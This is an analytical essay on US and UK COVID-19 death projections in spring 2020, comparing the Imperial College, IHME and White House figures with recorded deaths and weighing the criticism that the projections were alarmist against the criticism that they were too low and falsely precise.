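Birx, the task force's coordinator, explained where the figures came from. She said her team had reviewed 12 models, including those from Imperial and Columbia University. It had then gone "back to the drawing board" for a week or two and built its own estimates from reported cases, as she and her colleagues had done for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. The team learned only afterwards that IHME had been working in parallel and, according to Birx, had "ended up at the same numbers". Without mitigation, she said, "all of the flu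 models" predicted between 1.6 million and 2.2 million deaths. The upper figure matches the US total in Report 9, which came from a simulation first built for pandemic influenza.

Birx showed slides at the second briefing. A copy of the official transcript appears in The Goldfish Report's *President Donald J. Trump Approves North Dakota Disaster Declaration* (2020), a blog post named after another announcement made that day. She thanked "five or six" modellers from Harvard, Columbia, Northeastern and Imperial, whose work projected 1.5 to 2.2 million deaths without mitigation. The slide showed that epidemic as a large blue "mountain". If every American followed the guidelines, she said, the mountain would shrink to a hill, with 100,000 to 200,000 deaths. The slide put the upper limit at 240,000.

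Birx used the word "mitigation" differently from Imperial. In Report 9, the best mitigation package only halved the US death toll, to between 1.1 and 1.2 million. Reducing it to between 100,000 and 240,000 means preventing 84% to 95% of the deaths, which in Imperial's terms requires suppression. At an infection fatality ratio of 0.9%, that range implies only 11 to 27 million infections, or 3% to 8% of the population. More than nine in ten Americans would still have been susceptible, so the range, like Ferguson's figure of 20,000, applied only while restrictions lasted. Birx's presentation concentrated on the next 30 days and gave no date by which the deaths would occur, although a chart of daily deaths ran into June.

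Report 9 gave no US totals for suppression, so it cannot have been the published source of the lower range. The range must have come from other models, unpublished Imperial runs or the government's own calculations. IHME's work supported it only loosely. Its first central estimate, 81,114 deaths, was below the bottom of the White House range, and the top of its interval was about 162,000. The two ranges overlapped but were not "the same numbers".

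Birx told reporters that IHME's model provided the most detail about the likely course of the epidemic, and stated that it "assumes full mitigation". That was the crucial condition, and she deserves credit for mentioning it. She did not say what full mitigation consisted of, however, and the conditions that speakers attached to the figures changed from one answer to the next. The rest of the 31 March session survives in the rush transcript in CNN's *White House Coronavirus Task Force Briefing* (2020). Taken together, the two briefings produced these statements:

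| Speaker and date | Deaths | Condition given |
|---|---|---|
| Fauci, 29 March | 100,000 | Possible if the country does not mitigate as much as it is trying to |
| Trump, 29 March | 100,000 to 200,000 | The result of "a very good job" |
| Birx, 31 March, presenting slides | 100,000 to 200,000 | Every American follows the guidelines |
| Birx, 31 March, taking questions | 100,000 to 200,000 | Not every American does everything they should |
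| Fauci, 31 March | 100,000 to 200,000 | "That was full mitigation" |
| Birx, 31 March, on the upper limit | 240,000 | Ten or 15 more cities have outbreaks like New York's |

On Sunday, Fauci described 100,000 deaths as a possible result of doing too little, but by Tuesday that figure was the low end of the range projected if the country did everything. A legislator who followed both briefings could not have worked out whether better compliance would bring the toll below 100,000 or whether the range already assumed that compliance.

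A reporter asked how officials could hope to lower the projected death toll if it already assumed full mitigation. Fauci answered that this was what the model showed, but that models are only as good as their assumptions and new data might change the result. He called the number something "we need to anticipate, but we don't necessarily have to accept". Asked whether Americans should be prepared for 100,000 deaths, he said yes. He was trying to get people to take the projection seriously without giving up on a better outcome. But because the projection already assumed full compliance, a lower toll was possible only if the model was wrong.

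Birx told reporters that IHME's estimates relied heavily on deaths in New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, and might be too high if other places avoided such large outbreaks. Washington State and California had acted early and kept their case numbers low, and Charles reported in *Models Of Epidemic Predict Huge U.S. Death Toll* that Birx hoped other states would do the same. She said deaths would reach the upper limit of 240,000 if many other big cities resembled New York, but she did not believe this would happen. Neither she nor Fauci gave a probability for any part of the range in those answers.

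She did not mention the opposite risk, that deaths would be higher if states distanced less than IHME assumed. That risk was apparent at the same briefing, where a reporter noted that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had not issued a stay-at-home order but would give great weight to a task force recommendation. Pence replied that the task force would defer to state and local authorities, and Trump said he would intervene only if a governor was obviously wrong. DeSantis issued an order the next day, but, as Schroeder observes, much of the country never had the kind of lockdown that IHME assumed.

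Birx also told reporters that deaths would fall more slowly than they had risen. IHME's curves were symmetrical, so they could not show this pattern in any one place, but the national total could still decline slowly if states peaked at different times.

### What the White House left out

Outside experts could not check the range. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Experts, Trump’s advisers doubt White House’s 240,000 coronavirus deaths estimate* (2020), forecasters whose research the White House had used did not dispute the numbers but were mystified by how officials had arrived at them. The Press Herald's version of the report added that officials refused to explain how they had generated the figure and had not released the underlying data or set out a long-term strategy for reducing the death toll.

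Birx described 12 models, a separate government exercise and a match with IHME, which shows roughly what went into the range of 100,000 to 240,000. Her account does not explain how her team weighted the models, which distancing measures it assumed, how well it expected people to comply or why the range had those limits. Imperial had published a table of its compliance assumptions, so MPs could look up the ones behind Ferguson's figures, even if few did.

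The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Own Advisers Have No Idea Where Death Estimates Came From*, citing the Post, reported that Fauci had told task force colleagues that week, "You can’t really rely upon models," because too many factors in the pandemic were changing. This was consistent with his public remarks about assumptions, but blunter.

National Public Radio (NPR) contacted two of the researchers behind IHME's model and identified four assumptions that officials had not mentioned. According to the first heading in Brewminate's copy of NPR's report, the president's guidelines "are not what makes the difference". This fits IHME's definition of full distancing, which consisted largely of state-imposed measures. The federal guidelines advised people to work from home, avoid large gatherings and keep children out of school, but did not order anyone to stay at home.

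Press reports therefore differed on what the range assumed. *Trump warns Americans to brace* (Madhani, Freking and Alonso-Zaldivar, 2020) reported that 100,000 to 240,000 people could die even if the country maintained its current guidelines. Charles referred instead to the strict measures that most states had adopted. Both were fair readings of the briefing. A legislator relying on the first might conclude that the federal government had already done what the projection required, although under the second much still depended on the governors.

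### How the figures bore on the extension

The projections probably contributed to the decision to extend the guidelines. Birx said on 29 March that her team had brought the president the evidence to consider. Fauci said that he and Birx had gone over the data at length, and that the possible number of cases had "played a role" in avoiding relaxing the guidelines too soon. When asked about his earlier hope of reopening by Easter, Trump replied that nobody would want a new spike "when you hear these kind of numbers". On 31 March he introduced Birx by saying that she would explain the data that had "formed the basis" of the decision (Roll Call, *Press Conference*, 2020).

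These accounts come from the people who made the decision, who gave them within days while defending it. News reports support them but differ on what mattered most. According to a Reuters report, summarized by KFF Health News, the figure of 2.2 million prompted Trump to drop the Easter plan. Axios' *White House projects 100,000 to 240,000 U.S. coronavirus deaths* mentioned both the data and bleak pictures from New York hospitals. On 31 March, Trump talked at length about Elmhurst Hospital in Queens, near where he grew up, and about a friend who had fallen into a coma. The projections and the scenes in New York reinforced each other, and no one can separate their effects.

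Trump repeatedly cited the 2.2 million figure at both briefings and asked Birx to explain it. He presented it as what would have happened if the country had decided to "ride it out". On 31 March he also acknowledged the weakness of that scenario, saying he did not think people could have carried on with their lives because they would have seen others dying on aeroplanes and in hotel lobbies. But he kept using the full figure to show what the government's policy had prevented.

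At the end of March, President Trump had to choose whether to extend federal advice for another 30 days while most states kept their own restrictions. The projections were 2.2 million deaths if the country had never taken any precautions and 100,000 to 240,000 if it took nearly all of them. The difference of about two million deaths was the projected benefit of all distancing by everyone, and the extension was only one part of that. Officials did not present a projection at either briefing that compared deaths with and without the extension, given what the states were likely to do, although Birx spoke of the potential to save hundreds of thousands of lives.

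Schroeder makes a related criticism of the way the White House used IHME's model. IHME had projected a single scenario, in which strict measures lasted until the end of May. The White House cited it in support of a much shorter and looser extension, whose effect the model could not show. There were still good reasons to extend the guidelines. Hospitals in New York were under severe strain, deaths lag behind infections by weeks, and every model that Birx described supported more distancing.

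The White House range came too late to influence the largest law that Congress passed in response to the epidemic. Trump signed the relief package, worth about $2.2 trillion, on 27 March, two days before the first of the two briefings. Members could have taken Report 9's US total into account, since it had been public for eleven days by then. Trump said on 29 March that he had heard the figure of 2.2 million for the first time that day and "felt even better" about the law.

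The officials' projection also gave the president a standard for judging the government's performance. On 29 March, Trump said that if the country could keep deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000, "we all, together, have done a very good job". The projection was conditional and had no published derivation, and the standard was fairly lenient, since IHME's central estimate was lower.

### The fall to 60,000 and the May revision

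IHME updated its estimates frequently as new death counts came in. By 8 April, its national total had fallen to about 60,000, roughly a quarter below the first estimate. The comparison outbreaks now included Italy's as well as China's. The projection still assumed full distancing, so the total fell because the fitted curves now peaked lower or declined sooner, not because officials had found a better policy. Schroeder notes that the uncertainty range was still very large, but public discussion focused on the single figure.

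The new curves showed the first wave slowing by late April and ending in May. On 13 April, CNN reported that the IHME model, which the White House had cited, projected that deaths would stop that summer, according to ASCP's *Influential Model Predicts End To Coronavirus Deaths This Summer, But Experts Skeptical* (2020). Until IHME changed its method on 17 April, the model's symmetrical curve led almost automatically to a projected end to deaths.

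By early May, the estimate of 60,000 deaths had become untenable. The Week's *Trump's rosy COVID-19 predictions* quotes Birx telling Fox News on 3 May that the government's projections had "always been between 100,000 and 240,000" deaths with full mitigation. This was consistent with the slide of 31 March, though at the time she had called 100,000 to 200,000 the "real number". Legislators who had followed IHME's website in April had seen a much lower total. The same article, drawing on the Washington Post, describes a third source of numbers inside the White House. Trump had wanted data to justify reopening the economy, and a small team under Kevin Hassett, an economist and former presidential adviser, had produced its own model.

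Two further projections appeared the next day, 4 May. The New York Times published an internal update from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which projected that daily deaths would rise to about 3,000 by 1 June. The White House disowned the update, saying that the task force had not seen it and other agencies had not vetted it. WHYY's *White House rejects government report projecting rising coronavirus death toll* reported that more than 68,000 people had died by then.

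IHME also updated its projection that day to nearly 135,000 US deaths by the beginning of August, with an interval of roughly 95,000 to 243,000. It had replaced its simple death curve with a hybrid model that used a curve to estimate recent deaths and then a transmission model to project new infections. The transmission model accounted for how much people were moving about, so it could represent a rise in contacts as states lifted restrictions. IHME no longer assumed that full distancing would continue everywhere until the end of May.

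IHME's projected death total had more than doubled in under four weeks, from 60,000 to 135,000, and IHME had changed both the model and the scenario. Legislators could not tell how much of the increase came from correcting a curve that fell too quickly and how much came from states' decisions to reopen, the only part that resulted from policy. To separate the two, IHME would have had to run the new model under the old assumption of full distancing and publish the result beside the new total. Later versions offered several scenarios at once, including near-universal mask wearing, a steady easing of restrictions, and states reimposing restrictions whenever deaths reached a set level.

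## The case that the projections were alarmist

Some critics believe that the projections exaggerated the danger and pushed governments into restrictions that did more harm than good. Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky and a doctor, made this argument to Fauci at a Senate health committee hearing on 12 May 2020, while many states were reopening. Paul wanted each school district to decide whether to open in the autumn. He said that more people had been wrong with modelling than right and, according to the U.S. Senate transcript, expected the history of the epidemic to be one of "wrong prediction after wrong prediction after wrong prediction, starting with Ferguson in England".

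Paul did not say which of Ferguson's figures he meant or what conditions Ferguson had attached to it, and Fauci did not address the point in his reply. Paul also predicted that reopening would cause no surge, and hoped that the people who expected one would admit they were wrong. On 30 June, Fauci told the same committee that the country was recording more than 40,000 new cases a day, about twice as many as at the end of May.

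A month after Paul's remarks, *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) made the fullest academic version of the argument. It blamed the failure on poor data, wrong assumptions, secrecy, groupthink and a narrow focus on COVID-19 deaths. John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, and his co-authors thought an immediate lockdown made sense while tens of millions of deaths seemed possible, but objected to prolonging it once better data arrived. Jonathan Sumption, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, went further, telling The Freethinker in *The defence of liberty is a state of mind* (2022) that governments should avoid coercion altogether, and that "extravagant modelling exercises" lay behind their decision to use it.

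### The unmitigated scenario

In *Disregard of the Empirical; Optimism of the Will*, completed in early 2021, Campbell and Dowd (2026) dismissed Report 9 as modelling "a zero probability event". On this view, people do not carry on as normal while their neighbours are dying, so a death toll that assumes they do is irrelevant.

Ferguson and colleagues called the scenario unlikely in the sentence that introduced it, so the disagreement is about its use. Campbell and Dowd are right that it has no place in a forecast, because a forecaster who weights scenarios by probability would give it a weight of zero. Ferguson's defence is that modellers need a baseline without intervention. Such a baseline is useful for comparing packages of measures, but less useful for measuring what a government achieved, because many people would have stayed at home without being told to. Anyone who credits the government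 with the difference between 510,000 and 20,000 deaths is counting lives that people would have saved by themselves.

The simple final-size equation gives a rough estimate of the effect of voluntary caution. At Imperial's fatality ratio, about 380,000 people would have died if the public had voluntarily cut transmission by a third and sustained that reduction, and about 185,000 if they had cut it by half. Voluntary caution could therefore have greatly lowered the headline figure, but the toll would still have been catastrophic unless the reduction came close to 58%, the level at which an epidemic stops growing.

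Nobody knew in March how cautious people would be. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who advised the government, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in June that he did not think anyone could have predicted it. His own group had instead modelled a range of levels of compliance with the rules. Imperial could have done the same for spontaneous caution. Including a scenario in which people halved their contacts without government measures would have pre-empted much of this criticism.

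In The Daily Economy's *The Failure of Imperial College Modeling Is Far Worse than We Knew*, the economic historian Phillip Magness compared Imperial's international projections of 26 March 2020 with recorded deaths a year later. He chose four countries that had avoided lockdowns or used them sparingly, and added the United States. The projections below assume an R0 of 2.4.

| Country | Unmitigated | Population-wide distancing | Recorded deaths after one year |
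|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 66,393 | 30,434 | 13,496 |
| Taiwan | 179,828 | 93,712 | 10 |
| South Korea | 301,352 | 141,198 | 1,716 |
| Japan | 1,055,426 | 469,064 | 8,967 |
| United States | 2,186,315 | 1,099,095 | 563,285 |

Magness calculated that Imperial had overstated deaths in Taiwan by 1,798,180%. But at a fatality ratio of 0.9%, Taiwan's ten deaths correspond to about 1,100 infections in a country of more than 23 million people. Taiwan had kept the virus from spreading, so its death count cannot be used to estimate how many people would have died if the virus had spread.

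Sweden is a better test, because the virus did spread there and the government did not order a lockdown. Magness therefore compared it with the distancing and unmitigated scenarios. But Imperial defined its scenarios by how much contact people had, not by what the law required. Johan Giesecke, Sweden's former state epidemiologist, told MPs that contacts had dropped by about 70% after the government only asked people to reduce them. Imperial's suppression scenario assumed a 75% drop and projected 14,518 deaths in Sweden, close to the actual number. The match may be partly luck, since the scenario assumed contacts would stay that low for a year or more. Still, Sweden's experience is stronger evidence against the need for compulsion than against Imperial's estimate of what happens when contacts fall.

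Magness's *Imperial College Predicted Catastrophe in Every Country on Earth*, in The Daily Economy, extended the comparison to nearly every country. His best point is that even the suppression scenario projected too many deaths everywhere except in the 20 or so worst-hit countries, none of which had cut contacts by 75% for a year, as the scenario assumed. Part of the explanation is that the scenario started restrictions only when deaths reached 1.6 per 100,000 people, so a country that acted earlier should have had fewer deaths than projected. Many countries also failed to count a large share of their COVID-19 deaths.

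Magness also discussed an exchange in the House of Lords on 2 June 2020. Viscount Ridley, a Conservative peer and science writer, told Ferguson that researchers at Uppsala University had adapted Imperial's model and projected over 90,000 deaths in Sweden without a lockdown. Ferguson replied that they had not used or adapted it. The Uppsala team's published paper describes a new implementation of the framework that Ferguson and colleagues had published, so his denial was misleading about the method, although it was true of the program. Imperial's own highest figure for Sweden without mitigation was 90,157, so whose model it was matters less than either man suggested.

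The popular version of the argument drops the conditions. In July 2020, the television journalist John Stossel wrote in Townhall that Imperial had expected at least 1.1 million American deaths by that summer even with social distancing, about ten times the actual number. That figure was for a mitigation scenario, and most states had gone beyond mitigation. But the Imperial team bears some of the blame, because Report 9 gave no US total for suppression and no US projection below a million.

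### The fatality assumption

More specifically, Sumption complained that Ferguson had chosen a case mortality rate at the top end of the range. Giesecke made a similar point about models in general. He argued that epidemiologists almost always overestimate how deadly a new disease is, because early in an outbreak doctors see the sickest patients and miss the mild cases.

This bias is real, but Imperial had tried to correct for it by allowing for undetected infections. Its average fatality ratio was 0.9%, with an interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. The true value could still have been lower. On 26 March, The Washington Times (2020) reported a tentative conclusion by Oxford researchers that half the British population might already have caught the virus, which would have made it far less lethal than it seemed. Antibody surveys could settle this. Woolhouse told MPs in June that most of the government's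 models matched the survey results quite well, although the modellers had not used such data at the start.

A moderate overestimate of the virus's severity would have inflated Imperial's projected death toll without changing its advice against relying on mitigation. If twice as many people had caught the virus for each death, the shares of infected people who died or needed intensive care would both have been half as large. Peak demand for intensive care under the best mitigation package would then have fallen from about eight times the original capacity to about four times. Even after the NHS found more beds, projected demand was still three times capacity. For demand to fit within that expanded capacity, the fatality ratio would have had to be about 0.3%, below the bottom of Imperial's interval.

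### The largest number and the missing costs

Ioannidis and colleagues suspect that extreme forecasts spread more easily. A good example is the figure of 510,000, which became the number people associated with the report even though Ferguson and colleagues had left it out of their summary.

The critics' larger complaint is that nobody counted any outcome except deaths from COVID-19. According to Total Health's *The science of political coercion?*, Sumption considers the lockdown a panic response to the Imperial model and thinks nobody seems to have considered its side effects seriously. In *‘This is how freedom dies’*, he also objected that ministers had imposed the restrictions by decree "with minimal Parliamentary involvement". Parliament therefore had less opportunity to ask for an estimate of those side effects.

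In Report 9, Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they were not considering the ethical or economic implications of either mitigation or suppression, and warned that the social and economic effects of suppression would be profound. An epidemiology team can reasonably leave those implications out, but a government has to weigh them when it sets policy. Woolhouse told MPs that a balanced assessment would also have modelled the harms of lockdown, including lost health care, poorer mental health and damage to education and the economy, but that he had seen full published figures only for the epidemic. He had nevertheless supported the March lockdown as a short "panic measure", because cases were doubling every three or four days and nobody had a better idea.

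An exhibit published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) contains a proposal for such an assessment. Its author had worked with the economist Richard Layard on a method that converts the effects of each measure into changes in people's wellbeing, so that officials can compare them in one unit. Early results suggested that the government, by choosing lockdown, was putting an extremely high value on each extra year of life. But such a calculation needs a realistic estimate of deaths without the measure, and an unmitigated epidemic is the wrong comparison here too.

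Ioannidis and colleagues argue that high projections caused harm within the health system. In New York, Governor Andrew Cuomo had cited projections that the state might need 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive care units. On 10 April, 18,569 patients were in hospital and 4,908 in intensive care. Meanwhile, hospitals had postponed treatment for cancer and other diseases, patients with heart attacks had stayed away, and the state had sent thousands of COVID-19 patients to nursing homes to free beds. New York had closed most businesses in late March, so the gap between the projected and actual numbers does not measure the models' error. But a planner who considered only the risk of having too few beds would have missed these harms.

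Their other examples vary in quality. For Tennessee, they count a forecast as refuted because the same model gave a much lower figure a few days later. That shows the model was unstable, but a revised forecast is not an observed outcome. For Georgia, they compare a hospital simulator's projection of 23,000 deaths with the 896 deaths in the first month after reopening. In the announcement they quote, a month is the period over which the state would lift restrictions, and it is unclear when the deaths would occur. The federal projection that leaked in early May supports their case better. It put daily deaths at about 3,000 by 1 June, but the actual number was 731, even though states were reopening.

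*(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed (2020)*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses how Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, disagreed with Ioannidis and colleagues about how governments should act under uncertainty. Taleb argued that a few enormous pandemics account for most pandemic deaths, so governments should prepare for the extremes and ignore single best guesses. Ioannidis and colleagues replied that a long lockdown could be like fire insurance that costs more than the house. They wanted governments to consider extreme estimates of its harms too, and cited a projection of 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths by 2025. This is a fair demand, but it requires them to rely on another long-range projection.

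### Ferguson's earlier projections

The American journalist Michael Fumento argued in April 2020 that epidemic models had failed so often since the 1980s that governments should abandon them, according to a notice of his article (*The Repeated Failure of the Pandemic Models*, Fumento 2020). Magness likewise accuses Ferguson of "a long history of absurdly exaggerated modeling predictions". Three examples come up most often, and they differ in what Ferguson actually projected.

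| Disease and year | Projected deaths | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human form of BSE ("mad cow disease"), 2002 | 50 to 50,000 in the UK; up to 150,000 | The higher limit applied only if BSE had also spread widely among sheep | About 70 further deaths |
| Bird flu, 2005 | Around 200 million worldwide | The virus would have to start spreading easily between people and be as deadly as the 1918 influenza | A few hundred deaths |
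| Swine flu, 2009 | 3,100 to 65,000 in the UK | Government planning scenarios; the highest assumed that 30% of people fell ill and 0.35% of those died | 457 deaths |

The number of human deaths from BSE fell within the published interval, though near the bottom. Critics who quote only the figure of 150,000 leave out the lower limit and the assumption that BSE had spread to sheep. But an interval whose top is a thousand times its bottom is of little use to a minister. Even careful critics have misreported this example. In the first version of their paper, Ioannidis and colleagues attributed the 150,000 deaths to foot-and-mouth disease, which affects livestock, and they corrected the mistake two weeks later.

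Ferguson based the bird flu figure on the 1918 death toll, not on a model. He told the Guardian that about 40 million people had died in 1918 and that the world now had six times as many people, so the toll might be around 200 million. The population was only about three and a half times as large, which would have given roughly 140 million. The pandemic he was describing never happened, so the estimate was not tested, but it was a careless number to give a newspaper.

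The critics' strongest example is the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The figures were the government's, although Ferguson was one of its advisers. Even the lowest was nearly seven times too high, mainly because the virus was much milder than early reports suggested. An MP who remembered 2009 had good reason to ask in March 2020 whether modellers were again overestimating fatality. But by then hospitals in northern Italy were overwhelmed, which was evidence of severity that did not depend on how accurate modellers had been in the past.

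More recent evidence supports distrust of epidemic forecasts in general. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of the case forecasting models on the federal list did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. These models forecast reported cases, whereas Report 9 compared policies, so the result is weak evidence about Imperial's scenarios. Some forecasts in 2020 were also too low. Ioannidis himself estimated in April that the United States would have fewer than 40,000 deaths that season, and later published an explanation of why he had been so wrong.

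### The simulation code

Imperial published Report 9 without the code behind it. On 22 March, Ferguson wrote on Twitter that he had written the code more than 13 years earlier to model influenza, and that it consisted of thousands of lines of undocumented C code. The team released a tidied version some weeks later, after outside software engineers helped rework it. Programmers who examined that version complained that it was hard to test and that two runs with the same random seed could produce different results. The seed fixes the sequence of random events in a simulation, so the same seed should produce the same results.

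Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge researcher, then checked the results through CODECHECK, a scheme he had co-founded in which an independent person reruns the computations behind a paper. He reproduced the report's main results with small differences. His check shows that the published numbers came from the code and the stated settings, and that random variation between runs did not drive them. The code could still contain mistakes, because they would have affected his runs too. The check also did not test the assumptions about fatality, compliance or contacts.

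Calculations made without the code are a better check for programming errors. The final-size equation, worked by hand, gives about 520,000 deaths for an unmitigated epidemic in the UK. Imperial's simpler international model gave 490,000 for the UK and 2.18 million for the United States, close to the full simulation's US figure of 2.2 million. A programming error therefore cannot explain the headline figures. It could have affected the suppression scenarios more, since they depend on details such as households and the rules for starting restrictions. However, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had separately found similar results for the policies that both teams modelled. The critics' complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because nobody outside the team could inspect the program while ministers were deciding what to do.

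### What would have to be true

The most recent version of the argument relies more on evidence about what lockdowns achieved than on flaws in Imperial's model. David Paton, an economist at Nottingham University, wrote in UnHerd (2025) that the most comprehensive review of the research found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. He also cited the statistician Simon Wood's finding that infections in England were already falling before each national lockdown. Ioannidis and colleagues had expressed similar doubts in 2020. They wrote that Imperial's figures implied restrictions could reduce deaths twenty-fivefold, while data from American cities in 1918 suggested a reduction of 10% to 20%.

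Even if restrictions had little effect, the projections were not necessarily alarmist. If a government could prevent at most 20% of 510,000 deaths, more than 400,000 people would still have died, and the figure of 20,000 was far too optimistic. The critics' case also requires that the toll would have been low without a lockdown. Voluntary caution and the government's mid-March advice would then have had to cut transmission by about 58%, or by two thirds if R0 was 3, and people would have had to keep their distance for months without a legal order. Wood's finding, if correct, means that transmission had fallen that far by 23 March, but it cannot show how long it would have stayed that low.

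If they had not, hospitals could have coped with a mitigated epidemic only if the fatality ratio had been about 0.3% or less. The complaint about the harm done by lockdown doesn't require either condition to be fully met. It holds if that harm outweighed the benefit of preventing more deaths than advice and voluntary caution would have. Neither Report 9 nor the evidence given to MPs in March 2020 estimated that difference.

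## The case that the projections were too low and too certain

Other critics argued that the projections that assumed restrictions were too low, and that scientists and officials presented them too confidently. Britain locked down and most American states ordered people to stay at home, so both countries at least partly met the conditions these projections assumed. Recorded deaths are therefore a fairer test of them than of Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths.

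### The figures and the outcomes

Definitions of a COVID-19 death varied. In June 2020 the UK government's daily count covered people who had tested positive for the virus. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) counted every death certificate that mentioned COVID-19, which gave a higher total because many people had died without a test. In the United States, a confirmed death required a positive test, but states could also classify a death as probable from symptoms, known contacts or the death certificate. New York City recorded 6,589 confirmed and 3,778 probable deaths between 11 March and 13 April, according to figures a reader posted under *Hey! Let’s check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts*, an entry on a Columbia University statistics blog. Including the probable deaths raised the city's total by 57%.

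The table below uses the UK government's count and the national US count, which included probable deaths where states reported them.

| Projection | Condition | End date | Official count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson, 25 March: unlikely to exceed 20,000 in the UK | "Effectively a lockdown" | None given to MPs; two years in Report 9 | More than 40,000 by 10 June 2020 |
| IHME, late March: 81,114 in the US (38,242 to 162,106) | Full distancing in every state | August | About 155,000 in early August |
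| IHME, mid-April: 60,308 in the US (34,063 to 140,381) | Full distancing in every state through May | 4 August | About 155,000 |
| White House, 31 March: 100,000 to 240,000 in the US | "Full mitigation" | None given | More than 125,000 by 1 July; more than 500,000 a year after the briefing |

The UK death toll reached twice Ferguson's figure within eleven weeks, while many restrictions were still in force. It also exceeded the whole range he gave the BBC on 5 April, about 7,000 to 20,000.

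IHME's estimate of 60,000 deaths failed even sooner. Fox News' *Dr. Murray addresses concerns over COVID-19 models being used to guide policy* gave the projection as 60,308 on 20 April, when more than 40,000 Americans had already died. That left about 20,000 more deaths over the next fifteen weeks, or fewer than 200 a day. The count passed 60,000 before the end of April, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*, so roughly 2,000 people a day were still dying. In late March, IHME had projected a peak of 2,271 daily deaths on 15 April, as quoted in Nautilus' *Be wary of a model that shows a decline in COVID-19 deaths* (2020). Two weeks after that date, daily deaths were still near the projected peak, whereas the fitted curve dropped steeply after it.

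Some states never adopted full distancing, which may excuse part of the error. But by mid-April IHME could see what each state had done. Reopenings in late April or May also cannot explain why the death count passed 60,000 in April, because deaths lag infections by weeks.

IHME's first interval contained the eventual total, though near the top. In April, after three more weeks of data, IHME moved its central estimate further from that total and cut the upper limit to below it.

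The White House range looks the most successful of the four, partly because it had no end date. Cumulative deaths can only rise, so the total was bound to pass through the range if enough people died. The US total was within the range on 1 July and far above it the following spring, long after the distancing on which the range was based had lapsed.

### Tests of IHME's intervals

*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked IHME's daily forecasts state by state, which gave many more outcomes for judging its prediction intervals than a single national total would. It evaluated only the model's results. For each state, it compared IHME's projection of the next day's deaths, and its 95% prediction interval, with the number that Johns Hopkins University recorded. The recorded number should have fallen outside the interval in about 5% of states, but with the initial model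 it did in between 51% and 76%.

| Date | Inside the interval | Fewer deaths than the lower limit | More deaths than the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |

Some outcomes were above the intervals and others were below, so this is much better evidence that the intervals were too narrow than that the projections were too low. The intervals for 1 April became less reliable as the date approached. The outcome fell inside the interval issued three days earlier in 43% of states, inside the one issued two days earlier in 37%, and inside the one issued the day before in only 24%.

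Readers of the Columbia blog, which had publicised the findings, reasonably objected that many states were recording only a few deaths a day, and that hospitals and counties often reported them late or in batches. Even with perfect reporting, a state that averages four deaths a day will record between one and eight on most days by chance alone. One reader had found an IHME forecast of 28.9 deaths with both limits at 29, which suggests the intervals covered uncertainty about the fitted curve but not the daily scatter around it. A miss of two deaths in Montana would matter little to a hospital planner, but a 95% prediction interval for a daily count has to include that scatter.

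*A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) tested IHME's model and three others against daily deaths in New York State between 25 March and 5 June. When IHME's forecasts from the last week of March were checked up to 14 days ahead, 45.7% of the daily counts fell outside the 95% intervals. Across all four models, only 10.2% of forecasts came within 10% of the death counts used to train the models. Small numbers cannot explain these results, because hundreds of people were dying in the state each day. Bad data caused some of the errors. One Johns Hopkins series has a negative number of deaths for 19 April because of a later correction, and The New York Times, whose data IHME used, added probable deaths to its count in early May. The model with the most reliable intervals, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, produced its first forecasts on 16 April, after New York had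 made its main decisions.

IHME revised its model at the start of April, and its intervals then contained far more of the outcomes. Marchant and colleagues found 74% of states inside the next-day interval on 4 April, 84% on 13 April and 100% on 17 April. Coverage rose because the intervals were wider. The central estimates had not improved, and their errors on 4 and 13 April were larger than before. Marchant and colleagues measured the widening by dividing the width of the interval on each state's projected peak day by the number of deaths projected. This ratio rose sharply in the April versions.

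Chin and colleagues found that IHME's April intervals for New York were between about 300 and 2,000 daily deaths wide, yet contained only 74% of the actual counts. IHME was right to widen intervals that had been too narrow, but ranges this wide gave a governor little help in deciding how many beds to open. When IHME replaced the model in early May, it narrowed the intervals again. On 2 May, deaths in only 45% of states fell inside the next-day interval, and most of the other states had fewer deaths than the lower limit.

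IHME built its model to forecast hospital demand, but its forecasts of that demand were first too high and then too low. The intervals it issued between 25 and 31 March for intensive care in New York on 1 April were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, yet the actual number of patients was below all of them. From the third week of April the central forecasts were too low, and late that month they showed no intensive care patients by the middle of May.

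The results of these tests support the criticism that the projections were falsely precise, which can be true whether the projections were too high or too low. The researchers who ran the tests were not among those who thought the death projections too low. Two of them, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner, had written *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* with Ioannidis, who also worked on the New York study.

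### The objections to curve fitting

On 14 April, before the outcome was known, the epidemiologists and statisticians Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) argued in *Caution Warranted* that IHME's totals would prove too low because of its method. They supported stay-at-home orders and agreed that hospitals might run out of beds, but they doubted that IHME's curves could show how the epidemic would end.

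The model assumed that every state would adopt full distancing, and that distancing would have the same effect everywhere and keep working. But few epidemics had run their full course, so there was little data for estimating the shape of the curve. The best record came from Hubei, the Chinese province that includes Wuhan, where the authorities had imposed exceptionally strict measures after only 17 deaths. South Korea had also passed its peak, helped by widespread testing that let it isolate cases early. The examples therefore over-represented places that had controlled the virus quickly, and American states could not count on matching them.

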